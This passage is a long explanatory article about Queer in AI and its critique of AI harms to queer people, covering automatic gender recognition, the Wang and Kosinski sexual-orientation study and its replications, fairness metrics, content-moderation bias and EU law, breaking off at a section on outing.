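# Queer in AI on how AI harms queer people: face analysis, content moderation, outing and queer-led design

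## Queer in AI and the argument it makes

Queer in AI is a volunteer-run organization of queer researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) that has been active since 2017. Its members hold workshops at AI conferences, press publishers and conferences to respect people's names and pronouns, and help queer students pay for graduate school applications. The organization argues that AI harms queer people by guessing their gender and sexual orientation, suppressing their speech and exposing them through their data, and that queer people should therefore lead the design and auditing of AI. Queer in AI uses "queer" for people who are not heterosexual or not cisgender. A cisgender person has a gender that matches the sex on their birth record, and a transgender person has one that does not. A non-binary person has a gender that is not simply man or woman.

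### History and structure

Queer in AI began at the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Rebuilding Trust*, Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021) recall that some researchers, angry at how little the field included queer people, opened a queer forum in the conference app and met for coffee. They spent a year organizing and held their first workshop alongside the next NeurIPS, in Montreal in December 2018. Georgia Tech's *Queer in AI Fosters Inclusion in the Research Community* (2019) gives 2018 as the founding year, which matches the date of the first workshop rather than the 2017 meeting.

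For its first two years, the organization had a president and officers. According to *Queer in AI*, a case study that the organization wrote about itself (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), it gave them up because no person or committee could represent so varied a population and because prominent queer organizers often attract harassment campaigns. Most of the work now happens in Slack, where any member can watch a discussion and join in. Of 49 active channels, only the four in which people handle personal details are private. Some hierarchy remains, since experienced "core organizers" steer much of what the group does and paid administrators serve one-year terms. Ovalle and colleagues call the resulting tension an open problem.

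The community had over 500 members in 2021 and, according to the 2023 case study, about 870 in more than 47 countries. An undated page of Queer in Robotics, a group that uses the same workspace, lists more than 900 members in that workspace. The membership is unevenly spread. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the organization works in English, mostly at hours that suit Europe and the Americas, and has few links to queer networks in the Global South.

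Queer in AI remains active. In May 2025 its workshop published its first archival volume, *Proceedings of the Queer in AI Workshop* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2025), which Queer in AI (2025) attributed to a surge of research on queer people and language technology. NeurIPS (2025) announced a Queer in AI workshop for its December meeting in San Diego, and a joint event in Mexico City with groups for Latinx researchers and for women. In June 2026 members helped prepare a session in Montreal on collective responses to algorithmic harm (TISL Lab, *Common Ground*). The 2026 programme of IJCAI, an international AI conference, lists a half-day workshop on the future of queer AI.

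### Three texts and the harms they name

Queer in AI makes its case in three texts published in its own name. *Rebuilding Trust*, by five organizers, is a position paper on managing the risks of AI. It calls for continual testing by outsiders and for participatory design, in which the people a system affects co-design it. The case study has about fifty authors and deals mainly with the group's own programs, but its Appendix A contains the fullest statement of the theory. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop about bias bounties, contests in which an organization invites the public to find and report biases in its AI system.

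Between them the texts name these harms:

- Researchers and companies build software that assigns a gender or a sexual orientation to a face, a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character or identity from bodily appearance.
- Systems that recognize only men and women misgender non-binary people and leave them out of the data.
- Content moderation, a platform's removal, down-ranking or labelling of posts, suppresses queer words and queer users.
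- The same platforms fail to stop hate speech, and unwanted visibility draws harassment.
- Surveillance software and data from dating apps have outed people, revealing their sexual orientation or gender identity without consent.
- Publishers, search engines and registration forms deadname people, calling them by a former name without consent.
- Automated decisions can distribute medical care, jobs and credit unfairly.

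The organizers did not test deployed systems for these texts. For most of the list they cite research published elsewhere, some of it by members writing separately. For example, Ovalle and Subramonian co-wrote a 2021 paper with Dev and others on non-binary people in language technology, and Agnew co-wrote a 2021 paper with Dodge and others on the filtering of web text for language models. The measurements in these papers should be judged by their own methods, but a paper co-written by members is not independent confirmation of the organization's claims.

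### Fixed classes and fluid identities

The list reflects a claim about machine learning in general. The idea appeared early, in Georgia Tech's 2019 profile, which opens with the question of whether sorting data by gender is already part of the problem.

The programs at issue are classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. Designers choose the possible labels, and training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels on the examples. The program then assigns one of those labels to every new person. Ashwin and colleagues call such technology "inherently reductive and static". It is reductive because a short list stands in for many ways of living, and static because a label reflects only the moment when somebody recorded it. The organization understands queer identities as fluid and defined by the person concerned. Ashwin and colleagues also describe a feedback effect called cyclical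 erasure: designers assume two genders, the model sorts everyone into two, and its output then makes the assumption look natural.

Ashwin and colleagues limit this objection to machine learning systems "in their current form", and they praise some uses of machine learning, including a chatbot that The Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention organization for queer youth, built to train its crisis counsellors. Dennler and colleagues write more cautiously of a "tension" between classification and queerness. Their workshop participants did not reject categories outright either. One team complained that categorization ignores how labels change over time. Another said that some queer people find it affirming to identify with a category that others recognize, but that some find gender categories oppressive in themselves.

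The organization's own surveys also ask about gender and orientation. Respondents may tick several boxes, write their own answer or skip the question, and organizers then group the written answers for publication. This practice is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Rebuilding Trust* that sorting people by gender will inevitably harm many non-binary people, however inclusive the categories. It fits well with a narrower claim, that the harm comes when someone else permanently assigns a label from a short list. A form with a blank line and a way to change the answer later addresses much of that narrower objection, but a program that guesses gender from a photograph cannot, because the person photographed has no say in the result.

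### What a fairness formula takes for granted

Engineers who worry that a system discriminates often turn to a mathematical definition of fairness, and Appendix A of the case study is a critique of this habit. Individual fairness asks that a model treat similar people similarly. Group fairness asks for similar outcomes across groups, and one common version of it, demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

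P(decision = 1 | A = a) = P(decision = 1 | A = b)

Here "decision = 1" is the favourable outcome, A is a sensitive attribute such as gender, and a and b are two of its values. The left side is the probability that a person in group a gets the favourable outcome. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the two rates are 0.30 and 0.18, and the condition fails. To discover this, an auditor needs a value of A for all 200 applicants.

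Ovalle and colleagues object that standard methods assume such an attribute is known, measurable, discrete and static. Another hypothetical applicant, Robin, is genderfluid, meaning Robin's gender changes over time.

Robin has not come out to employers, and the application form does not ask about gender, so the value of A is unknown. The auditor can leave Robin out, but then the audit will not cover people in Robin's position. The alternative is to use software that guesses a gender from Robin's first name, which is automatic gender recognition, one of the practices Queer in AI objects to.

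Even if the form asks about gender identity, the answer can't measure it. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, and no document or test can stand in for that. The form records only what Robin is willing to tell this employer that day, and those with the most to fear will hold back more than others.

The form treats gender as discrete, with boxes for "man", "woman" and "non-binary". Robin fits different boxes at different times, and none of them exactly, but the choice of box determines which group's interview rate Robin's result will raise or lower. Adding a "genderfluid" box would give Robin an accurate label, but Robin would be the only person in that group, so the auditor could only get an interview rate of 0 or 1 for it.

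The formula assumes that a person's gender is static. Robin applies in March as a woman and is turned down, then applies in September as a man and gets an interview. If the gender label is updated, the two decisions fall into different groups and the formula doesn't show that they concern the same person, though someone investigating discrimination would want to compare them. If the March label is still on file, the formula counts the September decision in the wrong group.

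An auditor can fix some of these problems by dating labels and counting a person in several groups at once. Counting people this way makes the groups smaller and the rates less reliable. The measurement problem is harder to fix, because more data from the same form will be missing the same information.

Another reply, missing from Appendix A, is that discrimination often depends on how other people see someone. If a recruiter rejects Robin because Robin's name and clothes do not seem to match, the decision rests on the recruiter's impression, which can be crude and binary even if Robin's gender is fluid. An auditor could send out applications that differ only in name and pronouns and compare the responses, without knowing any real applicant's identity. This test can detect unequal treatment based on perceived gender, but it does not show how queer applicants fare in practice.

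Ovalle and colleagues' second argument is that equal treatment may be the wrong goal, even if every label were perfect. For example, a social network that recommends contacts without regard to identity could steer hostile strangers towards queer users, and it would do nothing for isolated queer people who are looking for others like themselves. They also argue that a fairness condition cannot fix a program whose task is impossible, as they believe detecting sexuality is. They trace unfairness to inequalities of power, whereas engineers tend to look for faults in a dataset, and they warn that the usual remedy of collecting more data brings its own dangers. They want systems that take queer identities into account. Given their other arguments, such systems would have to learn those identities from information that people volunteer.

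### Unobserved characteristics

The critique's central term, "unobserved characteristic", comes from *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One of the four, Jackie Kay, also co-wrote the case study. An unobserved characteristic is a trait that is usually missing from data, unknown or impossible to measure. The paper's standard examples are sexual orientation and gender identity, and it gives several reasons why such traits go unrecorded. Dataset designers may never have thought to ask about them. Privacy law or the danger of exposure may keep them out of the records. And because identities can shift over time and between social settings, trying to record them as fixed categories may be misconceived.

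Ovalle and colleagues use the idea to show the limits of mathematical fairness, whereas Tomasev and colleagues conclude from it that fairness research needs new methods. One of their examples shows why they want to keep measuring. A research team built a model to find patients who would benefit from preventive HIV medication, and it correctly identified 38.6% of future infections overall, 46.4% among men and 0% among women. The failure for women was visible because the data recorded patients' sex, but an equally bad failure for bisexual patients would have been invisible in records that left out sexual orientation.

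Two of the methods they discuss work without the sensitive label. In adversarially reweighted learning, one model makes predictions while a second searches the other data, such as postcodes, for clusters of people whom the first serves badly, and gives those people more weight in training. Distributionally robust optimisation changes the goal of training itself. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over everyone. The robust version, in simplified form, minimizes

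max over G of E[error | G]

where E is the average and G ranges over every group above a chosen size, whoever belongs to it. The attribute A has vanished from the formula, so Robin needs no label, and three of the four assumptions lose most of their force with it: nobody has to know Robin's gender, fit it into a box or keep it up to date.

The method may not protect a group as small as the genderfluid applicants to one employer, because such a group can fall below its size limit. Low error is also no protection where the records reflect prejudice, since a model that accurately predicts a biased recruiter's past choices will repeat them. Without labels, nobody can check afterwards whether queer people in particular fared better. Tomasev and colleagues add that stand-ins such as postcodes can introduce stereotypes, and that some fairness methods leak more private information about disadvantaged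 groups than about others. Ovalle and colleagues claim only that current approaches "largely rely" on observed attributes. These two methods are exceptions, and Appendix A does not discuss them.

Queer in AI's case about whether categories do justice to people rests on argument and on what queer people say about their own lives, because an accuracy score can't settle it. Experiments and audits test whether software can read gender or orientation from a body by comparing its output with people's own accounts. Finding out whether platforms silence or expose queer users requires records of systems in use, because a single report can prove that a harm occurs but not how common it is. The call for queer leadership rests partly on the principle that people should control what affects them, and partly on a prediction that queer people will notice harms others miss. Workshops and surveys can support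 the prediction, but a real test would compare their findings with those of auditors from outside the community.

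## Experiments on reading gender and sexual orientation from the body

### What counts as a gender

Since about 1990, researchers have been writing programs that assign a gender to a face. Their proposed uses include billboards that change with the passer-by, counts of women entering a shop, and alarms on bathroom doors. Anyone who trains such a program must first decide what counts as a gender. Keyes (2018) examined researchers' decisions in *The Misgendering Machines*.

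Keyes read 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading outlets for pattern recognition research. The review found that 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as something that cannot change and 60.3% as a matter of physique. Among the papers mainly about gender, 82.1% treated it as a matter of physique. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a photograph labelled "female", "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes also found 12 studies, mostly of social networks, that used gender recognition software as a research tool. None discussed the limits of the definition of gender built into the software.

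Keyes was the only person who judged the papers and counted implicit assumptions as well as stated ones, so another reader might get somewhat different percentages. It is hard to dispute that nearly all the papers assumed two genders, because the assumption usually shows in the data labels. The percentages describe how the papers define gender and don't measure how often the software gets people's gender wrong.

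### Error rates in commercial services

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested how four services that any software developer could pay to use, from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, classified gender from faces. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, each showing one clear face, with 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. The table shows how often the gender each service assigned matched the hashtag.

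| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

On average, the services mislabeled 1.7% of the #woman photographs and 29.5% of the #transman photographs. The researchers recorded an accuracy of 0% for #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender because all four services offered only two labels, neither of which could be correct for those photographs.

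The first two rows include trans people as well as cisgender people, since many trans men post only as #man. If the services misread these men more often than other men, the true gap is wider than the table shows. People who choose #transman may also look different from trans men who don't, and nobody knows whether that widens or narrows the measured gap. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their software on few trans faces. More varied training data might therefore narrow the gap for trans men and women, but it would not change the zero in the table.

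The harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. Keyes worries most about access control, where researchers have proposed alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a room. For a trans person, that could mean an identity check, removal from the building or a call to the police. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 transgender people, three of them technologists, about uses in marketing, security and robotics. None could think of a benefit to users. Seven thought that misgendering by a machine would be worse than misgendering by a person, some because a machine seems objective and others because nobody can correct it on the spot. Three expected it to feel the same, and three expected it to feel better, including one who said she would think the machine was stupid.

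Thirteen volunteers' answers about mostly imagined situations cannot show what transgender people in general think. Scheuerman and colleagues also note that a correct label might comfort someone. They describe a trans woman having a hard day with dysphoria, the distress of a mismatch between body and gender. The software labeled her selfie "lady" and "girl", though it labeled other women in the same position "man".

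### Why a third class does not help

Ashwin and colleagues reject engineers' proposals to fix these systems by adding a "non-binary" label. To train the new class, a developer needs photographs of non-binary people, and the program learns whatever those people's looks have in common. Ashwin and colleagues expect the people pictured to be white, Western and androgynous. The program would then still label a non-binary person with a full beard as a man, and might label an androgynous cisgender woman as non-binary. They add that "non-binary" covers every gender outside the binary, so a single class would wrongly treat them all as one uniform third gender, and that the new label would be as fixed as the old ones.

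One technologist whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed made the same point, saying, "The very premise is flawed." This person thought a program could not accurately infer gender from appearance, however many categories were added.

Ashwin and colleagues cite no error rates for a three-class system, and such a system could well beat chance on some set of photographs. Their argument would still hold, because the program would be guessing from appearance at something only the person can report. The same argument would be weak against using software to estimate how passers-by perceive someone. Clarifai came close to that in 2019, when it called its output "gender appearance" and used the labels "masculine" and "feminine".

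Researchers have also used motion sensors in phones, which record how a person walks, to infer gender. Anaelia Ovalle, a member of Queer in AI, wrote separately about this with Davi Liang and Alicia Boyd. Their 2023 position paper, *Should They?*, extends the objections to face analysis to data that people hand over without posing for a camera. It argues on grounds of privacy and data protection and reports no new error rates.

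### Wang and Kosinski's study

Attempts to infer sexual orientation drew far more public attention. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a neural network could judge sexual orientation from photographs of faces better than people could. They took 35,326 photographs from public profiles on a US dating website, all of white people who presented themselves as gay or straight.

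Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing neural network trained on photographs of celebrities to tell people apart, to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then fitted a simple statistical classifier, logistic regression, that used those numbers to produce a probability that the person was gay. They tested the classifier on people whose photographs had not been used to fit it.

According to Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019), Wang and Kosinski's classifier scored .81 for men and .71 for women with one photograph per person, and .91 and .83 with five. Human judges scored .61 and .54 with single photographs. Wang and Kosinski also built a version that used only the outlines and positions of facial features, which scored .85 for men and .70 for women with five photographs.

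Newspapers tended to read ".91" as "right about 91% of people". The score is the area under the curve, or AUC, and it means something else:

AUC = P(score of a random gay person > score of a random straight person)

A tester picks one gay and one straight person at random, and the classifier succeeds if it gives the gay person the higher score. Random guessing would succeed half the time. This task is much easier than picking gay people out of a crowd, because exactly one person in each pair is gay.

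Suppose a police force scans 1,000 people, of whom 5% are gay. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of gay people, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it passes over 80% of straight people.

- Gay people flagged: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- Straight people flagged: 0.20 × 950 = 190
- Share of flagged people who are gay: 40 / 230 ≈ 17%

Five out of six people on the list are straight, and the software has missed ten gay people. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) raised this base-rate objection in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* and also criticized sorting everyone into gay or straight. By Leuner's account, they suggested that a classifier should at least be able to report uncertainty.

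The low base rate is less reassuring when whoever runs the software wants only a short list. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang give the example of a classifier with an AUC of .91 applied to 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. A list of only the top ten would miss the other 61 gay men. These numbers assume five photographs of each man and a population like the dating site's, without the bisexual people whom the study left out.

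Kosinski and Wang say they meant the work as a warning. Companies and governments already had face recognition software, and the two researchers thought the public needed to know what it could expose. They say that they hesitated before publishing, and that they gave no advantage to anyone with bad intentions because every tool they used was already widely available. They also argue that privacy law will not stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, so the safety of gay people will ultimately depend on tolerance.

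### Faces or photographs

Wang and Kosinski found that gay men in their data had narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and that lesbians had larger jaws than straight women. In the part of the paper that sounded most like physiognomy, they explained these differences with a theory that hormone exposure before birth shapes both the face and sexual orientation.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed a more ordinary explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked at Google, and Todorov is a psychologist who studies how people judge faces. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women were more likely than straight men and women to wear glasses and to say they liked how they looked in them.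 Men under 31 who were attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache than men attracted to men, but by their forties the two groups were equally likely to have facial hair. Hormones before birth would not easily explain a difference that disappears with age.

They then tried to match the neural network without any photographs. A rule based on eyeshadow alone picked the lesbian out of a pair of women 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about lipstick, hair length and working outdoors among other things, raised this to 70%, close to the 71% the network achieved with one photograph of each woman. They argued that camera angle could account for the differences in face shape, since a selfie from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose. They suspected that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high.

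The survey shows that grooming carries enough information to produce such a score for women, but not that the network relied on it. The essay gives no matching figure for men, for whom the score was higher. Kosinski and Wang reply that their classifier did about as well on Facebook profile pictures as on dating photographs, but people choose their Facebook pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people identified gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

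Leuner, then a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the study with 20,910 dating-site photographs from many countries. With one photograph, the neural network version scored .68 for men and .77 for women. The basic result held up, but some details did not. Women were now easier to classify than men, the reverse of the original finding. Leuner suggests that some straight transgender women in the data may have contributed to this. The outline of the face had been among the best clues in the original study, and Wang and Kosinski had used it to support the hormone theory, but it was now among the worst.

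Leuner shrank each photograph to five by five pixels, which leaves little more than the main colors of the face and its immediate background. A classifier using these 25 pixels scored .63 for men and .72 for women, while one using the shape and position of facial features scored .62 and .72. Lighting, skin tone, hair and backdrop were thus as informative in this data as the measured shape of the face.

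The other tests give the critics less support. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation (0.16 at most), although Leuner had already excluded photographs taken at steep angles and so could not test the strongest form of the selfie argument. Balancing the male sample so that gay and straight men had facial hair equally often barely changed the score, and balancing for glasses made just as little difference. He also tested the models on the critics' own portraits, in which three people had each posed once in a stereotypically gay style and once in a stereotypically straight one. Every model gave each person the same label both times. Leuner put the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 512, but six portraits are too few to settle much, and his calculation treats the models as independent even though they were all trained on the same photographs.

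Leuner does not settle how much of the signal comes from bone structure and how much from style. Kosinski and Wang also count Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) as a successful replication, though its title names presentation as the source of the signal. Kosinski has moved somewhat towards the critics' position. In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), he answered the charge of physiognomy by saying that facial images contain much that is not biological, including self-presentation, image quality and head position.

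### Impossible, or too dangerous to build

The first of Ashwin and colleagues' two separate arguments against this technology is that sexuality is "inherently not detectable by a human or deep neural network", because it includes a person's romantic, sexual and emotional life and can change. GLAAD, an American organization that monitors how the media portray queer people, took a similar position. Its chief digital officer said, "Technology cannot identify someone's sexual orientation", as quoted by Stanford CIS, a center for research on the internet and society.

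This is wrong if it means that no program can beat chance, because Wang and Kosinski's classifier did, and so did Leuner's, on different people from different countries.

The results better support a narrower claim, that the programs predicted which of two labels people had given themselves on a dating site from things that go along with the label in a particular time and place. The results don't show that the programs could recognize desire in someone who had never signaled it. The original study included no bisexual people. People hiding their orientation, who have the most to lose from a detector, appeared only under the wrong label, if at all. If the predictions depend mostly on style, a detector should be worst at finding these people, but none of the experiments tested that.

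On this reading, the claim is about what sexuality is, so a classifier's AUC cannot refute it. The claim is also less useful in politics, because an official who hears that orientation can't be detected may conclude that there is nothing to ban.

The second argument, which does not depend on the first, is that a detector "regardless of how effective" could become a weapon for powerful institutions against queer and straight people alike. An accurate detector would out gay people, and even one as inaccurate as in the police example would out 40 of them and throw suspicion on 190 others, who may be unable to prove it wrong. Leuner counts at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts can carry the death penalty, and police in some countries already use dating apps to find gay men. Those police are unlikely to check a detector's accuracy before using it.

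The misuse argument is the stronger of the two, and Kosinski and Wang accept most of it, but they disagree with Queer in AI about how to respond. Ashwin and colleagues hold that even a participatory design process could not make such a system acceptable, so the only option left is to refuse to build it. Kosinski and Wang built a version to show that others could. Publishing such work can alert the people at risk, but it can also give the idea to governments that had not thought of it, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

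### Law and products in 2026

European law now treats automated recognition of gender and of sexual orientation differently. In 2021 the digital rights group Access Now and the LGBT campaign group All Out asked the European Union to ban both. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of systems that categorize individuals from their biometric data to infer their sex life or sexual orientation, race, political opinions, religious beliefs and some other traits, but gender is not among them. The ban applies however accurate a system is, which puts it closer to the argument that the technology will be misused than to the claim that it cannot work.

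However, the article exempts the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the categorizing of biometric data in law enforcement. The second exemption is an awkward gap given who Queer in AI expects to misuse these systems. The article covers only biometric data, so it does not apply to guesses based on purchases or "likes", though data protection law may still apply. It also does not bind governments outside the EU, including those that punish homosexuality with death.

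The EU AI Act's list of forbidden inferences includes neither gender nor being transgender. A shop in the EU may therefore still use software that sorts its customers into men and women, if it tells them and complies with data protection law. The Act classes biometric categorization by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It is unclear whether these attributes include gender, because an explanatory recital ties the phrase to a list in data protection law that omits gender.

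Several large vendors have withdrawn gender labels without a law requiring it. Google removed "man" and "woman" from its image labeling service in 2020, and IBM announced the same year that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender feature of its face service. As of 2025, Amazon's Rekognition service still labeled faces "Male" or "Female", though Amazon warned developers in the documentation not to use the result to determine anyone's gender identity.

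## What deployed systems have done to queer speech and privacy

### Why filters react to queer words

Queer people encounter content moderation far more often than face analysis, because large platforms use software to check most of what their users post. The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed word, so it can block a support group's message as well as an insult. More elaborate filters give each text a toxicity score. Developers pay people to rate thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, then train a model to predict the ratings.

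The model can learn a bad lesson even from accurate ratings. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a scoring tool called Perspective, found this in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If one comment in ten was toxic, then

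P(toxic | "gay") = (0.03 × 0.10) / 0.005 = 0.60

On such data, a model that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity will usually be right, but it will misjudge someone who writes "I am gay". The Jigsaw team reduced the problem by adding harmless text that contained the same words. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, a review of research, attributes the problem more broadly to training on majority-group data, but the Wikipedia figures suggest a narrower cause, which is that much of the text mentioning gay people was abuse.

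Extra examples help less with reclaimed slurs. A drag queen can affectionately call a friend a "bitch", and a stranger can send the same sentence as abuse. A program that reads only the sentence must give both the same score, so no cut-off will remove the abuse and keep the affectionate message. To tell them apart, the program would need to know who is talking to whom.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

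Researchers at InternetLab, a Brazilian research center, tested Perspective on this kind of speech. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on linguists who describe "mock impoliteness", playful insults that help queer people cope with hostility. The researchers collected tweets from 80 drag queens who had appeared on the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race* and a few other accounts, including those of Donald Trump and several white nationalists. Perspective gave each tweet a score from 0 to 100%, and the researchers averaged the scores for each account.

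| Accounts | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Drag queens | 16.68% to 37.81% |
| White nationalists | 21.30% to 28.87% |
| Donald Trump | 21.84% |

Many drag queens therefore scored higher than the white nationalists. When the team entered single words, "gay" scored 76%, "lesbian" 61% and "queer" 51%.

The comparison shows that the tool responded to rude words more than to hostile ideas, which a white nationalist can express politely. It doesn't show that a platform silenced anyone, because Perspective only estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and each website decides how to use the score. Twitter had not removed the tweets when the researchers collected them. Google plans to shut Perspective down at the end of 2026.

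### Filtered training data and a blocked chat

Word lists also shape the text from which language models learn. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a huge collection of web pages that Google assembled for training. Google's engineers had dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad words". For each identity term, the researchers calculated

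PMI = log [ P(removed and mentions term) / (P(removed) × P(mentions term)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if pages with a term are removed as often as other pages, and positive if they are removed more often. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest PMI of all the identity terms.

Some of the removed pages were the kind the filter was meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues, who include two members of Queer in AI, read 50 pages mentioning "lesbian" and 50 mentioning "gay", and judged only 22% and 36%, respectively, to be neither sexual nor offensive. The mistake was removing those pages. Ashwin and colleagues argue that models trained on text filtered this way make queer content harder to find in searches and more likely to be flagged by moderation software. Dodge and colleagues measured only what the filter removed, not these later effects.

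In Queer in AI's own case study, Ovalle and colleagues report that when AI conferences moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian", so attendees could not freely describe themselves or their research. The case study does not name the software or count the blocked messages, so it cannot show how common such blocks were.

### Removals that users report

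Platforms rarely let outsiders see their moderation logs, so researchers usually ask users. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), surveyed 909 American adults, recruiting extra trans people, other queer people, people of color and conservatives. They asked whether a site had taken down anything of theirs in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among trans respondents, 46% said yes, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. Trans respondents were also more likely to report losing a whole account this way (19%, compared with 10%).

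After the researchers adjusted for age, race, politics and other traits, trans respondents had 3.2 times the odds of other respondents of losing content. Being lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer multiplied the odds by only 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.7, which is compatible with no difference. The survey is therefore good evidence that trans users lose more posts, but weak evidence that queer users in general do.

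Conservatives also reported more removals than moderates did, so the team ran a second survey asking what the removed posts contained. Conservatives more often described misinformation or hate speech. Of 66 trans participants, 14 described posts that a site had removed as "adult" although they seemed to follow its rules. One had posted a selfie on Tumblr with their chest taped, and another had posted videos of their cats. The researchers could not see the posts, so they relied on participants' descriptions.

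These percentages measure how many people reported losing at least one post, not the share of posts removed. Someone who lost one post out of 2,000 counts the same as someone who lost five out of ten. To calculate a removal rate, a researcher would need to know how many posts each group made, but platforms seldom record which users are queer. The European Union now requires platforms to file their reasons for removals in a public database, but the entries do not include the poster's gender identity or sexual orientation.

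Other research has similar limits. According to DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023), the studies that document LGBTQ+ users' experiences are qualitative. The *Algorithmic Bias Report* (2021), by the online newsletter Salty, found that Instagram disproportionately removed marginalized people's posts and sexualized their bodies. Haimson worked on Salty's research too, so it is not fully independent of the larger survey.

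There is better evidence for one decision. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes research on a case before the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A transgender and non-binary couple had posted two bare-chested photographs on Instagram, with their nipples covered, to raise money for one partner's chest surgery. After alerts from automated systems and reports from users, Meta removed both posts as sexual solicitation. Meta admitted the mistake and restored the posts once the Board took up the case, so the evidence doesn't depend on the users' memory or their reading of the rules.

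### Abuse that stays online

Queer in AI also objects when platforms remove too little. Ashwin and colleagues welcome research on using machine learning against online hate. Tomasev and colleagues propose software that flags abuse for human moderators, and they note that cyberbullying of adolescents is linked to depression and suicidal thoughts.

According to GAY45's *Hate Becomes Evidence*, staff at the Brazilian group Código Não Binário could not keep up with a wave of mockery and threats online. In February 2026 the group launched a collective lawsuit and TybyrIA, an AI system it built to find and catalogue anti-LGBT+ hate speech. Cataloguing is a safer use of an imperfect classifier than deletion, because if a person checks the entries, a mistake wastes some of their time without silencing anyone.

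Large American platforms have loosened their rules. In January 2025 Meta said it would use automated detection mainly for illegal and severe violations and wait for users to report the rest. Its new policy also permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation. YouTube dropped gender identity from the list of protected groups in its published hate speech policy, though it said enforcement had not changed. In its 2025 *Social Media Safety Index*, GLAAD scored six platforms out of 100 for their policies and product features on queer safety. TikTok scored highest, with 56, and X lowest, with 30. The scores don't measure how often moderators get decisions right.

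Less automated moderation should reduce wrongful removals. Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of Facebook content views that involved bullying or harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% over the same period. Meta did not say how either change affected queer users.

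Suppression has continued under the looser rules. In January 2025 the newsletter User Mag reported that Instagram had hidden search results for hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian and #trans from teenagers for months. Meta called this an error and lifted the block. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported a wave of restrictions on accounts belonging to queer groups and abortion advisers. Repro Uncensored, a campaign group, had counted 210 removals and severe restrictions that year, up from 81 in 2024. Meta denied targeting such groups. The count covers only incidents the campaigners learned of and doesn't separate queer groups from the others, so it can't show how much the suppression of queer speech grew.

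### Outing by apps, police and schools

Ovalle and colleagues blame outings on "AI-enabled surveillance systems" combined with monitoring of dating apps and other online spaces, but several of the incidents they cite resulted mainly from ordinary data sharing.

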